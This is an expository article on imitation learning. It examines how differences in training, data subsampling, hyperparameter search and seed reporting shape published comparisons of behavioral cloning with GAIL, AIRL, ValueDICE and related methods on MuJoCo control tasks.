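# Baseline tuning and statistical reporting in comparisons of behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

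## What is compared, and what is claimed?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Researchers use it when a behavior, such as driving or walking, is easier to demonstrate than to define as a numerical goal. Behavioral cloning, the simplest method, uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the expert's action in a given situation. Inverse reinforcement learning first uses the recordings to infer a reward, a numerical score for each moment of behavior, and then trains an agent by trial and error to maximize its total reward.

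Many papers report that inverse reinforcement learning outperforms behavioral cloning. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared one such method with cloning on nine simulated control tasks and found it ahead on all but one, often by a wide margin. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, re-ran cloning on several of the same tasks with stronger optimization and different models, and it came close to the expert on most of them. The idea behind cloning had not changed, so much of the disagreement must come from how people ran the experiments.

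### A walking robot

In Walker, one of Ho and Ermon's tasks, a controller moves a two-legged figure in the MuJoCo physics simulator. At each time step, the simulator outputs a state, 17 numbers that describe the body's posture and motion. The controller then outputs an action, six numbers that set the forces at the joints. The policy is the rule for choosing the action. It is written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and in this work it is a neural network. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, so they include gravity, friction and the mass of each leg.

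Walker also has a built-in reward, given mainly for moving forward. The environment return is the sum of this reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase such a sum. An imitation learner is supposed to learn only from demonstrations, which are recordings of the expert's states and actions, without seeing the built-in reward. The researchers keep the return for scoring the finished policy.

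The "expert" in Ho and Ermon's experiments is a policy they trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward and then recorded. On Walker, it averaged a return of 6,717, while random actions averaged 0.57. Papers often rescale returns to a normalized score, (score − random) / (expert − random). A policy with a return of 5,000 on Walker would then score 0.74.

### Copying the actions

Cloning searches for the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. It minimizes

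L(π) = −Σ log π(a|s), summed over all state-action pairs (s, a) in the demonstrations.

A pair adds more to the sum when the policy gives the expert's action a lower probability. For continuous joint forces, the policy commonly outputs a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted action. In that case, minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action.

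Behavioral cloning keeps both the objective and the data fixed during training, which *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2023) lists among its advantages. Its weakness is that the sum includes only states s that the expert reached, so if the expert never makes a mistake, the data don't show how to recover from one. Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations won't reveal this gap, because they are missing the same states.

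### Learning a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning alternates between two steps:

- Fit a reward function under which the expert's behavior scores better than the learner's.
- Train the learner's policy by reinforcement learning on that reward, then return to the first step with the learner's new behavior.

The demonstrations alone do not determine the reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so each algorithm needs another principle to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Many older algorithms also solved a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward, which took a great deal of computation.

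Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), avoids the full inner loop. It adds a second network, the discriminator D, which takes a state-action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1: high if the pair looks like the learner's, low if it looks like the expert's. Both networks train on one quantity,

E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where E is an average over the learner's or the expert's pairs. Updates to the discriminator push this quantity up, and updates to the policy push it down. (The full objective has an extra term that favors randomness in the policy, which Ho and Ermon switched off for every task but one.) The policy's reward is −log D(s, a), so expert-like behavior earns more. The two kinds of update alternate in small steps, and at the ideal end point the learner visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert,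 in the same proportions. Many later papers flip the convention, so that a high D means "expert", and their formulas look different for that reason alone.

At that end point the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair. It no longer favors any behavior over any other, and nobody could use it to train a second robot. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning for this reason. Their own algorithm, AIRL, aims for a reward that outlives the training run. Its discriminator has a fixed form (here high D means "expert"):

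D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor just below 1, and g is the reward to keep. The h terms account for shaping, which means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so demonstrations from one environment can't be used to distinguish the true reward from its shaped versions. The difference matters once the dynamics change, because a shaped reward can still credit an action for the state it led to under the old dynamics.

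Fu and colleagues proved that g matches the true reward up to a constant if both g and the true reward depend only on the state, and the dynamics are deterministic and meet a condition on how states connect. Restricting g to the state can lower returns. On HalfCheetah, another MuJoCo running task, the state-only version averaged a return of 892, compared with 1,840 for a version whose g also depends on the action and 1,811 for the expert. Their standard benchmark comparison with GAIL used the version that includes the action, which performed about as well as GAIL but lacks the guarantee. Readers therefore need to know which version "AIRL" refers to in a results table.

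### Why reward learning should win

The main argument is about compounding errors. If a cloned walker misplaces a foot slightly, it ends up in a posture absent from the demonstrations. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from the demonstrated postures. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on the resulting extra cost grows with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound for a cloned policy that errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits, where each step costs at most 1. Over T steps, the policy costs at most T²ε more than the expert, and in some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically with T.

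*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The first mistake occurs at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps, and summing over t gives a loss of at most the order of T²ε, capped at T. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the learner loses about 48 steps on average in an episode of 1,000 steps and about 187, nearly four times as many, in an episode of 2,000. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

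A learner that trains on the states it visits itself can get closer to those smaller figures. For a policy with error rate ε on its own states, Ross and colleagues proved a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If the expert could not recover, u can be of order T, and the advantage over cloning disappears. Their algorithm, DAgger, trains on the actions the expert says it would have taken in the states the learner reached, so the expert must be available during training.

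GAIL and its relatives need no such expert, since they run their own policy in the environment and correct it there using the learned reward. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) extended the linear bound to this family. It describes imitation as a game in which an opponent picks the reward function that best separates learner from expert. A learner that solves the game to within ε falls short of the expert by at most order Tε, whereas the bound is of order T²ε for methods that use only the expert's recordings, such as cloning. Ho and Ermon had made the stronger claim that compounding error "is not an issue" for inverse reinforcement learning.

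The two bounds define ε differently. In Swamy and colleagues' linear bound, ε is the error left over in solving the game, while in the quadratic bound it is cloning's error rate per step. The theorem does not establish how small adversarial training can make the game error. With T = 1,000 and constants ignored, an ε of 0.1 in the linear bound and an ε of 0.0001 in the quadratic bound both allow a loss of 100. Supervised learning may well reach the smaller ε more easily than two networks training against each other reach the larger one.

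Later theory gives cloning a better bound in some settings and a worse one in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that cloning with the log loss above avoids the quadratic growth when the expert is deterministic and the candidate policies, which each use the same rule at every time step, include the expert's own. In the paper's experiment on a version of Walker, the loss in reward, with rewards rescaled for episode length, did not grow as episodes got longer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) found a worse bound for problems with continuous actions, such as joint forces. The cloned policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in T, even when policies are smooth and simple and the system damps disturbances, though cloning avoids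 this if the demonstrations are spread widely enough.

Their negative result also covers inverse reinforcement learning that never runs its policy in the environment. So the protection against compounding errors seems to come from running the policy in the environment, and learning a reward is one way to use that experience.

The other argument for reward learning is that a learned reward can remain useful when the dynamics change. Suppose one of the walker's legs becomes heavier. The cloned policy still outputs the joint forces that suited the old body, so the robot may fall. A reward for moving forward remains valid, and further reinforcement learning can find a gait for the new body. Fu and colleagues make this case for AIRL, with tests on a maze whose walls had moved and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. The argument doesn't apply to GAIL, which produces only a policy. It also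 assumes that the reward-learning agent can train again in the new environment, while the cloned policy gets no further training.

### What each method uses up

Cloning requires no interaction with the environment once the demonstrations exist, while GAIL requires a great deal. Ho and Ermon ran GAIL on Walker for 500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 25 million environment steps. They used 75 million steps for Humanoid and 1.5 million for balancing a pole on a cart. The demonstration datasets were much smaller. Each trajectory supplied about 50 pairs, so the smallest Walker dataset, with four trajectories, held about 200.

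In a simulator, those steps take only computing time. A physical robot making 50 decisions a second would have to walk for almost six days without a break to match the Walker figure, and it would fall often early in training. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that GAIL needs a lot of interaction with the environment. It used about as much as their reinforcement learning algorithm had needed to train the experts from the true reward, and they suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the amount. Their comparison therefore shows which method does more with few demonstrations when environment steps are unlimited. For someone with a real robot and a patient demonstrator, demonstrations may be easier to get than environment steps.

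### What "A beats B" depends on

Suppose a table gives reward learning a normalized score of 0.9 on Walker and cloning 0.6. The gap could come from the algorithms or from several other choices, and the demonstrations are the first to check. Nearly all the methods that Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank reviewed came with their own newly generated expert data. Some researchers also subsample, keeping only every n-th state-action pair of each trajectory. Ten trajectories subsampled to a tenth of their pairs contain as many pairs as one complete trajectory but tend to cover more of the state space, so results from the two kinds of data are not comparable.

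Results also depend on the training setup, including the size of the network, the length of training and how overfitting is limited. Reward learning also uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, and replacing an old one with a newer one can raise the score with no change to the imitation method. Small details can affect the score too. GAIL's original reward, −log D, is always positive, so in a task that ends when the robot falls, it rewards staying upright, whatever else the robot does. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank note that, depending on the task, even a constant reward can outperform learned rewards because of such biases.

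Many of these values are hyperparameters, which the researcher fixes before training starts. One full set of them is a configuration. Five learning rates, four network sizes and three strengths of regularization (a penalty against overfitting) make 60 configurations. The number of configurations a researcher tries is the search budget. The best of 60 will usually look better than a single one, even when the method is the same.

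Researchers also need a rule for selecting the best configuration. For cloning, the rule might be the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations or the highest environment return, but the second uses the reward that an imitation learner is supposed to do without. A similar choice arises within a single run, where researchers can report either the last policy or the best one found during training.

Two runs of the same configuration differ because training starts from random network weights and draws its data in random order. The seed is the number that fixes this randomness, and repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of a score was luck. This matters for Ho and Ermon's Walker results, where cloning's return was 5,947 with 11 demonstrations, 1,264 with 18 and 1,599 with 25. More data should not make a walker that much worse. Each figure averages 50 episodes of a single trained policy, so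 its error bar shows only the variation between episodes, not between training runs.

A researcher who runs a method with several seeds must still reduce the scores to one number. Five runs that score 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.8 and a median of 1.0. A second method that scores 0.9 on every run has a higher mean but a lower median.

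## How were the cloning baselines trained in the early papers?

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, set out to explain why GAIL often outperforms cloning. For this observation, they cited Ho and Ermon's paper and the two later papers that introduced the algorithms Discriminator-Actor-Critic and ValueDICE. Teaching material also uses Ho and Ermon's results. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates GAIL's advantage with their scores on one task, Humanoid. All three cited papers also contain remarks in cloning's favor, and none fully describes how cloning was trained.

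### GAIL's results

Ho and Ermon recorded up to 25 trajectories on most of the MuJoCo tasks and up to 240 on Humanoid, a 3D walking figure with 17 joint controls. Their scores on the normalized scale for the smallest and largest datasets are as follows:

| Task | Fewest trajectories | Cloning | GAIL | Most trajectories | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −0.04 | 1.01 | 25 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
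| Hopper | 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 25 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 4 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 25 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 4 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 25 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 0.13 | 1.07 | 240 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| Reacher | 4 | 0.82 | −0.61 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

With four trajectories, cloning did no better than random actions on three of the tasks, while GAIL came close to the expert on two of those and reached 0.73 on the third. With 25, cloning trailed by 0.05 on Hopper and by a little over 0.2 on HalfCheetah and Ant. Ho and Ermon reported that, given enough data, cloning performed satisfactorily on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant but never passed 60% of the expert's level on Humanoid. For Walker, this holds only for the dataset of 11 trajectories, where cloning scored 0.89.

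Reacher, in which a small arm reaches for a target, was the exception. Cloning did very well there and needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Ho and Ermon responded by trying three weights (0, 0.001 and 0.01) on the term in GAIL that favors randomness in the policy. With four trajectories, a weight of 0.001 improved GAIL's average return from −67 to −32, but cloning scored −11. With 18 trajectories, the best of the three weights gave −5.04, compared with −4.76 for cloning. This GAIL weight is the only hyperparameter they report varying, and they varied it on the one MuJoCo task where cloning was ahead.

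### The held-out split

Ho and Ermon used the same policy network for every method, with two hidden layers of 100 units. For cloning, they trained on 70% of the state-action pairs, in batches of 128, until the validation error on the other 30% stopped decreasing. This common guard against overfitting does not use the environment return.

The blogger danieltakeshi (2017) ran the released code and reported in *OpenAI's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Code* that, for cloning, the code scores the policy that did best on the validation data, while for the other methods it scores the policy from the last iteration. In this respect cloning had a small advantage over GAIL.

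The split also had a drawback, especially where data was scarce. With four trajectories, or about 200 pairs, cloning trained on about 140 and kept about 60 for validation. Ho and Ermon describe no such split for GAIL, whose discriminator could presumably learn from all 200. An error estimate from 60 pairs is noisy, so chance partly determined which cloned policy they scored. They also describe splitting pairs rather than whole trajectories. If they split at random, most validation states had close neighbors in the training data, and a low validation error was weak evidence of how the policy would do on a new trajectory.

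The larger problem is that the held-out pairs, like the training pairs, come only from states the expert reached. Two policies with nearly the same validation error can therefore earn quite different returns, and more training might raise the return after the validation error has leveled off. Ho and Ermon report only one stopping rule, so their experiments can't show whether it would have. They report neither a learning rate nor a weight penalty for cloning, and they don't mention a search over either. The only search they report for GAIL is over the randomness weight on Reacher, so the paper contains no evidence that they tuned GAIL harder than cloning, though they may have.

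### Every twentieth step

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* to need less interaction with the environment than GAIL. GAIL uses each batch of experience for one round of updates and then discards it. Discriminator-Actor-Critic stores past experience in a buffer and reuses it to train both the discriminator and the policy. It also learns a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, whereas GAIL implicitly assigns that state a reward of zero. Kostrikov and colleagues report that Discriminator-Actor-Critic needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL on average.

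Kostrikov and colleagues gave each method four demonstrations and kept every 20th step, starting from a random offset. They describe this as Ho and Ermon's procedure. That would explain the 50 pairs per trajectory, since keeping every 20th step of a 1,000-step episode leaves 50. Ho and Ermon report the number of pairs but not the reason for it. Kostrikov and colleagues say the purpose was to make the task harder, because cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on full trajectories.

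This is a reasonable way to design a benchmark, because researchers can't rank methods that all match the expert. But it narrows what the result means, because the data was scarce only because the researchers discarded 95% of each recording. Someone who has recorded 1,000 steps of a robot walking would normally train on all of them.

One of the paper's side experiments shows how weak subsampling had made the cloning baseline. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator so that it output 0.5 for every state-action pair. With the reward −log(1 − D), the agent earned about 0.69 at every step until it fell, whatever it did. It reached a return of around 1,000 without using any demonstrations, which was roughly a third of the expert's return and higher than cloning's. Kostrikov and colleagues ran this test to expose a bias in the reward function, but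 it also means that a method could beat cloning on this task without having learned anything from the expert.

They used ten seeds, far more than Ho and Ermon had on the larger tasks, and averaged ten episodes per seed. Their plots show the mean with a band of half a standard deviation, so the spread looks half as wide as it would with the full standard deviation. They ran the original code for GAIL. They describe their own policy network, which had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and how they stabilized its training, but they give no details of the cloning network, its regularization or its stopping rule.

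Not all recent papers subsample. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) describes keeping one step in 20 as a way to make a low-data task, and turns subsampling off for all baselines "for fairness", except in one appendix test. Its methods learn from one complete trajectory of 1,000 steps, which has five times as many pairs as the four subsampled trajectories in the 2018 paper.

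### ValueDICE

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, went further and removed the separate reinforcement learning step. Their algorithm, ValueDICE, compares two distributions: d_L, over the state-action pairs the learner visits, and d_E, over those the expert visits. It minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which satisfies

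−KL(d_L ‖ d_E) = min over x of { log E_expert[exp x(s, a)] − E_learner[x(s, a)] },

where x can be any function of state and action. Estimating the last average normally takes fresh data from the learner. To avoid this, the researchers replaced x(s, a) with ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)], where ν is a new function to learn and a′ is the learner's action in the next state s′. Along a trajectory, successive terms then cancel, and the last average shrinks to (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀, a₀)], which involves only starting states. ValueDICE can therefore train on the expert's recordings alone, although in the main experiments it also used some of the learner's own experience. It never produces an explicit reward, so it is a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning rather than an example of it.

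The main ValueDICE experiments used one or ten of Ho and Ermon's expert trajectories. With one trajectory, cloning usually failed to match the expert, while ValueDICE matched or outperformed Discriminator-Actor-Critic on every task except Walker. With ten, cloning recovered the expert's performance too, as the paper notes.

That second result is hard to reconcile with the GAIL paper. With 11 trajectories, Ho and Ermon's cloned policies scored only 0.19 on HalfCheetah and 0.28 on Hopper, even though the 2019 paper used demonstrations from the same source and produced its cloning curves with the original GAIL code. Subsampling is the most likely explanation. Ten complete trajectories contain about 10,000 state-action pairs, while Ho and Ermon's 11 contained about 550. However, the 2019 paper doesn't report whether its demonstrations were subsampled. The network may also have differed. The 2019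 paper's appendix lists two layers of 256 units for "all algorithms", but it is unclear whether that includes the cloning runs made with the older code.

The appendix also contains the fairest test in these early papers. Cloning and ValueDICE each learned from one trajectory, with no environment steps. Cloning received the same regularization as ValueDICE's policy, a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular. ValueDICE still performed better. The paper reports matched regularization only for this test, not for the main curves. It also doesn't report how the penalty's strength was chosen, and a value that suits ValueDICE may not be the best one for cloning.

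### A later comparison with three seeds

Xu and colleagues mainly contributed theory, but they also reran the comparison. They trained experts with SAC, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave every method except DAgger the same three complete trajectories of 1,000 steps. They report scores as discounted returns, which weight a reward t steps into the episode by γ^t. The discount factor γ therefore determines how many steps count substantially toward the score, roughly the first 1/(1 − γ).

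With γ = 0.9, a horizon of about ten steps, cloning's average was higher than GAIL's on all three tasks. With γ = 0.999, a horizon of about 1,000 steps, cloning earned 13% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah, 18% on Hopper and 32% on Walker, while GAIL earned 81%, 98% and 92%. Xu and colleagues interpret these results as support for their bounds, in which cloning's loss grows faster with the horizon than GAIL's does. They add that cloning becomes competitive with many demonstrations.

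The results are hard to reconcile with the 2018 remark that cloning competes with GAIL on full trajectories, because these trajectories were complete. They also look worse than Ho and Ermon's, whose cloned policies scored 0.84 on HalfCheetah and 0.95 on Hopper with fewer than half as many pairs (about 1,250). Ho and Ermon's pairs came from 25 trajectories instead of three, which may have helped. The experts and the scoring also differed, so it's impossible to tell from the two papers alone which difference mattered.

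Training is another possible explanation. Xu and colleagues ran cloning for a fixed 100,000 updates with batches of 128, or more than 4,000 passes through the 3,000 pairs. They report no validation split or regularization. In a second experiment with the same configuration, which trained the network to predict the environment's next state, they noted that cloning tended to overfit. For GAIL, they compared several strengths of a gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator's output from changing too sharply, and found that moderate values worked best. They report no comparable search for cloning.

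### The protocols side by side

The last column of this table adds a recent example, *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* by Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025). They propose ContraDICE, which learns from expert demonstrations, unlabeled demonstrations and examples of behavior to avoid, without interacting with the environment.

| | Ho and Ermon (GAIL) | Kostrikov and colleagues, 2018 (Discriminator-Actor-Critic) | Kostrikov and colleagues, 2019 (ValueDICE) | Xu and colleagues | Hoang and colleagues (ContraDICE) |
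|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 1–10 on classic control tasks, 4–25 on most MuJoCo tasks, 80–240 on Humanoid | 4 | 1 or 10 | 3 | 1, plus other data |
| Source | Own experts, trained with TRPO | Not reported; set-up follows Ho and Ermon | Ho and Ermon's demonstrations | Own experts, trained with SAC | D4RL, a public collection |
| Subsampled | About 50 pairs per trajectory; method not reported | Yes, every 20th step | Not reported | No | Not reported |
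| Cloning's network | 2 layers of 100 units | Not reported | 2 layers of 256 units, stated for "all algorithms" | 2 layers of 100 units | Not reported |
| Cloning's regularization | Not reported, apart from early stopping | Not reported | Same as ValueDICE's policy in the offline test; otherwise not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cloning's stopping rule | Error on a held-out 30% of pairs | Not reported | Not reported | 100,000 updates | Not reported |
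| Search for cloning | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Search for other methods | GAIL's randomness weight, on Reacher | Not reported | Not reported | GAIL's gradient penalty | Two hyperparameters of ContraDICE |
| Seeds | 1 on the larger tasks, 7 on Reacher and the classic tasks | 10 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Statistic | Mean and standard deviation | Mean and half a standard deviation | Mean and half a standard deviation | Mean and standard deviation | Mean and standard deviation |

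None of the five papers reports a search for cloning. The researchers may have run one and left it out, so this doesn't prove that they neglected cloning. But every search the papers do report was for a competing method, and readers can't check whether cloning received similar attention.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Hoang and colleagues published their code, used public data and trained with five seeds on every task. They ran the official code for four of the rival methods without changing the algorithms. Using the official code protects against a faulty reimplementation, and other researchers can check the work, but this doesn't ensure that the rivals' hyperparameters suited the new datasets.

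ContraDICE itself had two hyperparameters, α and β, set separately for each of the 18 datasets. On some of them, the score depended heavily on β. On one HalfCheetah dataset, where 100 is the expert's score, ContraDICE scored 2 with β = 10 and 83 with β = 15. Hoang and colleagues reported these sweeps along with the values they used, which were not the best in the sweep on three of the eight locomotion datasets.

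Cloning averaged 2.9 across the datasets when trained on the single expert trajectory and 26.4 when trained on the unlabeled mixture, while ContraDICE averaged 94.1. ContraDICE had both sources and the bad examples, so the algorithm alone does not explain the gap. The paper gives only the loss function for cloning's training, which is less detail than Ho and Ermon gave nine years earlier.

Other recent papers state choices that earlier ones did not. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) studied a simulated racing car with 1 or 20 demonstrations. Their method first clones several policies, then uses reinforcement learning to steer toward situations where those policies agree. They separately scored the cloned policy, the checkpoint with the highest training score and the final checkpoint.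 In the few-demonstration setting, the highest-scoring checkpoint beat the best cloning average by 61% or 112%, depending on which of two experts had supplied the data. Choosing that checkpoint requires access to the task's true score, and readers can see how much the choice contributed because the final checkpoint's score is also reported. With more demonstrations, one version of cloning performed strongly.

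So reporting is better on some of these points and no better on others, and a handful of papers can't establish a trend for the field. Disclosure also doesn't make a comparison fair. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game with pegs and a ball, lists the speed limits for each method. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 meters per second, and cloning's rarely exceeded that. GAIL could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps, although the simulator's motor model was based on commands of at most 0.2. A difference in score between GAIL and cloning would partly reflect the speed limits.

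## How much does careful training improve behavioral cloning, and why?

Two groups retrained behavioral cloning on the MuJoCo tasks and obtained policies that performed nearly as well as the expert. Spencer and colleagues used 25 demonstrations, a larger network and a long training run. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, used a single demonstration and a penalty on large network weights. Several earlier papers had reported much lower scores for cloning, possibly because of poor training or subsampled data. Another possible explanation is that the tasks are so easy that a well-trained network needs little more than one complete demonstration.

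### Twenty-five demonstrations

Spencer and colleagues averaged behavioral cloning's return over seven seeds on seven tasks. Three are small classic problems with a few discrete actions, and the other four involve controlling simulated robots in MuJoCo.

| Task | Expert | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 |
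| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 |
| Walker | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4487 ± 164 | 4605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 |

Careful training made cloning much better on Walker and moderately better on HalfCheetah, but changed little on Ant and Hopper. On Walker, cloning earned 97% of the expert's return, while Ho and Ermon's cloned policy had a normalized score of 0.24 with the same number of trajectories. A share of the expert's return is not quite a normalized score, but the two are close enough for this comparison. HalfCheetah went from 0.84 to about the expert's level. Cloning earned 80% of the expert's return on Ant and 92% on Hopper, compared with Ho and Ermon's normalized scores of 0.77 and 0.95.

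Spencer and colleagues write that cloning was within the expert's error margin in nearly every case. On Ant this is true mainly because the expert's returns varied so much. They do not define the ± values. They also report two sets of results for HalfCheetah. In the appendix, cloning scored 4388 ± 495 against the expert's 4515 ± 111. Its average was 217 points lower than in the main table and its spread more than three times as wide, though both results are near the expert's. The appendix adds Reacher, the task on which cloning had already beaten GAIL. Cloning scored −4.9 ± 2.4 on it, against the expert's −4.4 ± 1.3.

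For the robots, they trained experts for 3 million environment steps with SAC, the reinforcement learning algorithm Xu, Li and Yu also used. The cloned policies had two hidden layers of 512 units each, compared with 100 per layer in Ho and Ermon's. They trained for 20 million optimization steps, 200 times as many as in Xu, Li and Yu's comparison, at a learning rate of 0.001. For the classic tasks, one layer of 64 units and 100,000 steps were enough.

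The appendix gives no batch size, regularization or stopping rule, and does not mention subsampling. If the trajectories were complete, each robot's dataset had up to 25,000 state-action pairs, about 20 times as many as Ho and Ermon's. The improvement on Walker could then come from the extra data as easily as from the larger network or longer training. Spencer and colleagues say that they repeated experiments in which Ho and Ermon, among others, had found cloning weak, and that "stronger optimization and different model classes" produced reasonable results. They publish no breakdown of those repeats, so the contribution of each change is unknown. Their tables show that cloning can come close to the expert, which leaves little room for another method to do better on these tasks, but they include no adversarial method for direct comparison.

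### One demonstration

At the other extreme, Li and colleagues gave each method one complete trajectory from the demonstrations released with ValueDICE and no access to the environment, and ran five seeds. They first reproduced the published result, with ValueDICE ahead of cloning. They then saw from the training curves that cloning did well early on, but its return fell as training continued.

They diagnosed overfitting, which is plausible given the sizes of the network and the dataset. They copied ValueDICE's network, which has two hidden layers of 256 units and, for Walker, about 72,000 weights. One trajectory of 1,000 steps supplies only 6,000 recorded joint forces. The network can fit these very closely and still produce erratic actions in states between the recorded ones.

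Their remedy was weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss:

L(θ) = Σ (f_θ(s) − a)² + λ Σ θ².

Here f_θ(s) is the network's predicted action, θ stands for its weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network with large weights can change its output sharply between neighboring states, so the penalty favors smoother policies. With a small amount of weight decay, cloning performed as well as ValueDICE and nearly as well as the expert. ValueDICE's implementation also includes a regularization penalty, and ValueDICE performed poorly when Li and colleagues removed it.

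This is the clearest evidence that training alone can make cloning look weak, because only the penalty changed while the data, tasks and network stayed the same. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the 2020 comparison in which cloning, trained on three complete trajectories, fell far short of the expert over the long horizon. The two papers used different experts, networks and scoring, but the newer result makes overfitting a likely reason for the low scores in 2020, since that training run made thousands of passes through the data with no reported regularization.

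Spencer and colleagues' much longer runs did not end in the same collapse. They used 25 trajectories rather than one or three, and more recorded states leave a network less freedom in how it behaves between them. Longer training may therefore help cloning when data is plentiful and harm it when data is scarce, so a fixed number of updates is a poor rule for a study that varies the number of demonstrations.

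Li and colleagues do not report how they chose λ. If they compared several values by environment return, cloning benefited from the true reward. ValueDICE would have benefited too if the strength of its penalty was chosen this way.

### A baseline that was already regularized

Kostrikov and colleagues had already regularized cloning in their offline test, and ValueDICE still outperformed it. The two papers report different results for regularized cloning with one trajectory, and at least two differences in set-up could explain this.

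One difference is that Kostrikov and colleagues used orthogonal regularization, which penalizes weight matrices whose rows are not perpendicular, with a coefficient of 0.0001. This penalty may not restrain overfitting as well as weight decay does.

The other difference is the policy's output. The cloned policy in the ValueDICE paper was stochastic: for each state the network produced both the center μ and the width σ of a bell curve over actions. For a single joint force, the loss on one recorded pair is then

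−log π(a|s) = (a − μ(s))² / (2σ(s)²) + log σ(s) + constant.

As the network fits the recorded actions more closely, it can lower this loss further by shrinking σ. Because the first term divides by σ², the remaining errors then influence the updates more and more. In this network μ and σ also share their hidden layers, so changes that improve σ can disturb μ. Li and colleagues found that this version of cloning performed very poorly, and they blamed the shared layers. They replaced it with a deterministic policy, which outputs one action and trains on squared error. This change loses nothing at test time, because researchers normally run only the predicted action μ.

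Li and colleagues acknowledge that the original choice was meant to be fair, since ValueDICE's policy is stochastic too, but here identical settings put one method at a disadvantage. Neither paper reports training the stochastic policy with weight decay or the deterministic one with orthogonal regularization, so we can't tell which difference mattered more.

### When ValueDICE becomes cloning

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the two methods should perform alike offline. ValueDICE trains a policy π against a second function ν, with π pushing an objective up and ν pushing it down. Setting the discount factor γ to zero removes every term that involves the next state. The algorithm treats each recorded state as a possible starting state, so what remains is

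J = log average[exp ν(s, a)] − average[E_π ν(s, a′)].

Both averages are over the recorded states s. In the first term, a is the expert's recorded action, and in the second, a′ is an action drawn from the policy.

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, so that ν can take any value for each state-action pair independently, and suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. If the policy gives some probability to an action the expert did not take in a recorded state s, that state-action pair appears in the second term of J but not in the first, so raising ν there lowers J without limit. The policy can prevent this only by always choosing the expert's action in every recorded state. J then cannot fall below zero, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents. Copying the expert's actions, as behavioral cloning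 does, is therefore optimal. J does not depend on how the policy behaves in states outside the recording.

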